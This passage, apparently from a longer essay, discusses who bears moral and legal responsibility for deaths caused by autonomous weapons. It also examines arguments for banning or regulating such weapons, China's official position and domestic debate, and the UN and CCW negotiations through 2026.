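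Sparrow writes that respect for enemies requires somebody to accept responsibility for the decision to kill them, or at least to be capable of being held responsible. The colonel can accept responsibility without being guilty, and this may be enough to meet much of Sparrow's demand. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and who rightly feels something that a bystander need not feel. The colonel is in a similar position. The families would have no culprit to blame, but that would also be true if a careful human soldier had made the same mistake.

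None of this resolves Sparrow's original case, in which a bomber kills soldiers it knows are surrendering. That looks like murder, and an apology from a colonel would be an inadequate response. Du's position implies that no machine could be a murderer, so either the people who built or used the bomber are to blame, or nobody is.

### Driverless cars and weapons

Du supports the proposal with a comparison from law. According to the Chinese abstract, most legal scholars who study driverless vehicles think that the manufacturer, the seller and the user should bear liability, and that the car is not a responsible party. The English abstract makes the stronger claim that this majority view proves Du's way of distributing moral responsibility is rational.

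The comparison supports one part of Du's view. Lawyers have found ways to deal with self-driving machines without treating them as persons, and they could do the same with armed robots. The comparison is weaker as evidence about moral responsibility, because the law often makes people pay even when they have done nothing wrong. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer owes compensation for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. One reason is that the manufacturer can insure against the loss and spread the cost over its customers, while an injured pedestrian cannot.

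The party that pays compensation for a death may not be the one held criminally responsible. Four months after Du's article appeared, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber reached a settlement with her family within days, and prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Filler warns of a similar pattern in armies, where senior leaders can plead that they lacked knowledge or control while people below them are held accountable.

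Compensation works less well in war. American law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime. The Supreme Court has also protected manufacturers of military equipment from claims over its design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about. The family of an enemy soldier therefore has almost no chance against an arms company, whereas an injured pedestrian can sue a carmaker. Two of the parties on Du's list would escape the liability that the comparison relies on.

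The government's role is different too. With cars, it sets safety rules and investigates crashes, but it does not usually build or drive the vehicles. With war robots, the same government may write the specifications, approve the design, order the attack and investigate the result. The kind of mechanism Du wants would need an investigator outside the chain of command and records that the army could not secretly delete. Filler notes that an AI system can keep a better record of a decision than a frightened human can. Arkin's ethical governor, for example, could log each rule it checked. But Filler distinguishes this traceability from accountability, because a log can show how the machine reached its output without making anyone answer for it.

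### Commanders and states

Filler answers Sparrow by appealing to the traditions of command. US Navy regulations make a captain responsible for the ship even while asleep, and the navy relieves the captain of command if the crew's negligence causes a collision with another ship. Filler applies the same rule to machines, so a commander who delegates the execution of an attack remains responsible for it. As machines become too fast for anyone to interrupt, the commander has to exercise judgement earlier, by choosing the targets, the area and the limits. Filler compares accepting an algorithm's advice without question to ordering artillery fire on an unverified report.

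The example gives Filler's argument less support than it needs, because losing a command is a professional penalty that a navy can impose without proving a crime. In criminal law, "command responsibility" is a narrower doctrine. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are guilty of crimes committed by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and on the usual reading a robot cannot commit one because it has no guilty mind. A prosecutor could still charge a commander who deliberately used a robot to kill prisoners, just as if the commander had used a rifle, but a careful commander would probably go free.

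State responsibility avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that some military AI makes individual responsibility harder to establish, but argues that it raises no unique problems for state responsibility. A state is always responsible for the effects of its autonomous weapons, because a commander has to authorise their use. For machines that could rewrite their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, Pacholska suggests treating them like organs of the state, as international law treats soldiers and officials. A state is responsible for its organs even when they disobey instructions, so it would be responsible for the robot that learned the wrong lesson about stacked rifles, regardless of what the colonel had signed.

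Holding the state responsible fits Du's inclusion of government bodies and gives the families somebody to address. But the state answers only for breaches of the law, and Pacholska finds that the law was unclear about the effect of mistakes even before AI was involved. Some lawyers think that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaches no rule. If they are right, and the same standard applies to robots, the state whose army was careful may owe the families nothing. It can still choose to pay. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States made condolence payments to the families of civilians without admitting fault, but it did not offer them to the families of enemy fighters.

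## Whether to restrict or ban autonomous weapons

Du has no documented statement for or against a ban on autonomous weapons. The 2014 article cites *Losing Humanity*, which calls for a ban, and Armin Krishnan's *Killer Robots* (2009), which proposes regulating military robots through international law. Du therefore knew of both options but did not necessarily endorse either. The abstract of the 2017 article does not mention a ban.

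The closest evidence comes from Du's work on sex robots. In *The Ethical Debates About Sex Robots and Its Reflections*, Du (2022) discusses whether people should campaign against sex robots, as the British anthropologist Kathleen Richardson has done since 2015. The paper also covers disputes over the objectification of women, consent, deception and social isolation. Du wants moral design and a "bottom line" for the robots, better ethical norms, and a comprehensive system for preventing risks. Most of this advice would be pointless if nobody made sex robots, so Du evidently does not want to abolish them.

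This is weak evidence of Du's position on weapons. A bottom line is a limit that nobody may cross, and it could be a ban on all autonomous weapons or only a ban on giving them nuclear warheads. Unlike people who buy sex robots, a war robot's targets also haven't chosen to be involved. Du could consistently allow sex robots under conditions and forbid autonomous weapons outright.

### The case for a ban

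In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic asked states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a treaty and national laws. They thought such weapons could not follow the laws of war, for reasons like Sharkey's, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the harm they caused. They also worried that an autocrat could use robots against the population without the risk that soldiers would refuse orders.

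Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons wanted it adopted early, before armies came to depend on them. In 1995 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war. Armies did not yet depend on these lasers, so they were easy to give up. Anti-personnel mines had been standard equipment for decades when most states banned them in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty.

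The best argument for a ban holds even if Arkin is right that robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers in the same attack. Suppose a robot's attack kills half as many. If governments then order more than twice as many attacks, because none of their own soldiers will die, more civilians die overall. A UN resolution quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists dangers of this kind, including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. According to Zhu, Qiao and Su, some developing countries go further and hold that no machine should have the power to kill, however good it becomes.

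Enforcement is the main difficulty. A blinding laser is a single device with a single purpose, whereas software can add autonomy to almost any drone, missile or ship. An owner could make a remotely controlled drone autonomous with an update hours after an inspector had examined it. States sometimes ban weapons without being able to inspect for them. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspection system, and it has helped to make those weapons disreputable, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge programme.

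A pre-emptive ban would also come late. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that armies are deploying more and more autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in conflicts including those in Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran. Campaigners for a ban now have to persuade armies to give up weapons they already use.

### Rules that keep humans in control

Many governments, and the ICRC since 2021, favour a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons, such as those whose effects nobody can predict, and set conditions for using the rest. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

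Human control in this sense does not require a person to approve every shot. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which recommends controlling the weapon's settings, restricting where armies use it and keeping suitable human supervision. For example, the commander of a drone that homes in on radar transmitters could limit it to one type of radar, a ten-kilometre square of desert and half an hour in the air, and keep a radio link to call it off. The commander would not know which radar the drone would hit, but would know roughly what it could hit. A commander who sent an equally autonomous drone to look for armed men in a town for a whole day would not know even that.

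This approach deals directly with what makes the weapons dangerous, and it lets navies keep the guns that shoot down incoming missiles. It also helps assign responsibility, since investigators can ask whoever set the limits to justify them.

States disagree about whether such rules should be binding. Zhu and colleagues, who held 21 interviews with delegates and observed six meetings of the CCW expert group, describe two camps. Thirteen countries, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, wanted a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and require other autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable and explainable. The United States and five allies proposed voluntary "good practices" in 2022, such as human oversight from development to use and operator training. The United States originally preferred the phrase "human judgement" to "human control", and argued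 that no single standard of judgement suits every case.

Zhu and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to national interests. Countries with advanced arms industries trust themselves to supervise the weapons and want to save soldiers' lives. Countries without such industries cannot keep up and fear becoming testing grounds, as South Pacific islands were for American, British and French nuclear bombs. A Russian general said in 2017 that Russia had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria. Poorer countries also have few experts to send, and some sent a single delegate or an intern to the talks. These circumstances help explain countries' positions, but they do not make either side's arguments wrong.

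Speed is the biggest problem for rules of this kind. If the enemy's machines fire within half a second, a human supervisor makes an army's own machines slower to respond, and commanders will want to remove the supervisor. Zhu and colleagues expect that great powers may let machines make more firing decisions for this reason. An army could lawfully develop a supervised weapon in peacetime and switch off the supervision on the first day of a war. A ban that allowed remotely controlled drones would have a similar weakness.

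### Relying on existing law

The case against a new treaty is that the laws of war already apply. They forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. Wood argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants falls on people rather than weapons. On this view, a commander who sends an unsuitable robot into a town already breaks the law, and a treaty would only add the risk of forbidding something useful, such as a missile that needs some autonomy to turn away when it detects a school bus.

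The United States has argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise, and has cited the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defence systems as machines that help people to aim at incoming weapons. However, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews supervising the system had little time to question the information it gave them.

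The main problem with existing law is that it leaves too much undecided. It requires commanders to take precautions, but does not specify how long before an attack they may make their judgement or how large an area that judgement may cover. Two honest lawyers could disagree about whether a robot that patrols a town for a day is lawful. Each state also reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, so other states cannot tell how strict the review was. In 1995, states found it worthwhile to ban blinding lasers specifically, even though general rules against indiscriminate attacks and unnecessary suffering already existed.

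### China's official position

China supports a ban, but on a very narrow class of weapons. In a paper for the CCW expert group in April 2018, it listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapons system:

1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. It works without human intervention or control for the whole of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures people regardless of the conditions, the situation and the target.
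5. It learns from its environment and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

The same week, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a 2022 paper, China used the five characteristics to define "unacceptable" systems, which it said states should prohibit. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war.

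Readers usually take the definition to mean that a system is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Critics reply that almost no real weapon has all five, and examples support this. The Korean sentry gun has an off switch. A robot that learned in the field to treat stacked rifles as a sign of an ambush would be lethal, autonomous and able to evolve, but it would still choose between targets, and its army could recall it. An old-fashioned landmine comes closer to meeting the definition. It kills without human control, it cannot tell a soldier from a child, and many types cannot be disarmed from a distance, but it does not learn, so the definition would not cover it either.

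No sensible army wants a weapon that attacks anything and cannot be stopped, and using one would already be illegal. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by adding an off switch. The American analyst Elsa Kania suspected that the ambiguity was deliberate. She noted in 2018 that the Chinese air force had published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms the same day as the delegation's statement.

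China's position has a reasonable defence. The CCW works by consensus, so a ban has to start with terms every major power can accept, and states can extend it later, as they did with the CCW's rules on mines in 1996. The laser protocol is also narrow. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, and Zhu and colleagues point out that armies may still use powerful lasers against satellites. A weapon that nobody can stop and that develops beyond its instructions would also be the most dangerous kind, even if nobody has one yet.

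The 2022 paper's conditions for acceptable systems are stricter than its ban, which critics sometimes overlook. If people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time, an army could not use a drone that keeps searching for targets after the enemy has jammed its radio link. But the drone might not count as unacceptable either, because it chooses its targets and does not evolve. Many of the weapons that worry other governments are like this drone, and China's two categories do not settle whether to allow or ban them.

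### The debate inside China

Chinese writers on the subject generally want limits, and most write more about governance than prohibition. In 自主武器如何变革未来战争 ("How autonomous weapons will change future war"), Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019), both then at the National University of Defense Technology, reviewed a book by the American analyst Paul Scharre. They saw its central question as whether people should let machines decide who lives and dies. They found Scharre's standpoint limited but recommended the book, including its discussion of why arms control had stalled. In 2020 Long and Xu Nengwu wrote about the obstacles to arms control for lethal autonomous weapons, possible ways around them and how China should take part.

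He and colleagues work at a medical university in Dalian, but some of their funding came from a military theory project of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Like Du, they want a bottom line, and theirs is that military AI must not cause a major disaster for humanity. They also want continued work on the accountability gap and more international discussion. Their bottom line doesn't specify which weapons would risk such a disaster, so people who disagree about a treaty could all accept it.

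The July 2025 article in *PLA Daily* is blunter about the danger. According to Dang's *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*, the article's three authors wrote that humanoid military robots "clearly violate" Asimov's first law, and that killings by them would inevitably bring legal charges and moral condemnation. The authors asked for research rather than a ban, though a campaigner could use the same premises to demand one. The army's newspaper printed these worries without giving the authors' affiliations, so the article does not necessarily show that the army shares them.

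Zhu, Qiao and Su want ethics to come first in any international rules. They also point to a 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI, which calls for accountability mechanisms and operator training. Du had called for accountability mechanisms for robots in general four years earlier, but so had many others, and there is no sign that Du influenced the position paper.

Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson think the political terms of China's debate will make international agreement easier in some ways and harder in others. For example, Chinese and Western diplomats can both sign a text that requires human control, even though Chinese writers mean by this control led by the Communist Party.

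Du's known work is more about design and responsibility than about sovereignty or the Party. It combines ethical design, limits on use and named duties, an approach that fits best with rules that keep humans in control. But Du could also accept a narrow ban like the one China proposes.

### Where the UN talks stand

In 2023, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the Assembly's first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with China among the 8 states that abstained (CADE, *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*). The full Assembly then adopted it by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

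China abstained again on the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which passed by 166 votes to 3. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and the United States voted in favour. The 15 abstainers also included India, Israel and Iran, as well as Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states, which have reason to want any weapon that might hold off a larger Russian army.

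In November 2025 the committee voted by 156 to 5 to ask the CCW to finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to later negotiations. The United States had supported a 2024 resolution on military AI in general, but it opposed a similar one in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected that the resolution might lead towards global governance. China neither opposed that resolution nor abstained, judging by the UN's published list of states. In 2026, 163 states backed a further resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

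These resolutions are not binding. The CCW could produce binding rules, but it decides only by consensus. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed there on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The next step was the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had earlier called for a treaty by 2026, urged delegates to move towards binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

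Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the talks in detail, from the standpoint of someone who wants a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority of states supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. One draft said the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only where necessary. That wording would have conceded much of the argument to the states that think existing law is enough.

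The majority kept making concessions. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft on the screen was still a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By half past three, the states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate", dropped the prohibitions and restrictions, and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without specifying its legal force.

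About 100 countries had favoured going further, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as a softened agreement to talk for two more years. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward in a statement quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ministry is right that states now have a mandate to draft something, which they lacked before, but any one of them can still stop the draft from becoming binding.

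Zhu, Qiao and Su predicted in 2023 that states might agree on a new protocol but probably not on strict requirements for human control. So far they have agreed on less than that. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules must now go outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did in the 1990s. The General Assembly is one possible forum because it decides by vote, so no single country can block it. A treaty made there would still bind only the states that chose to join.
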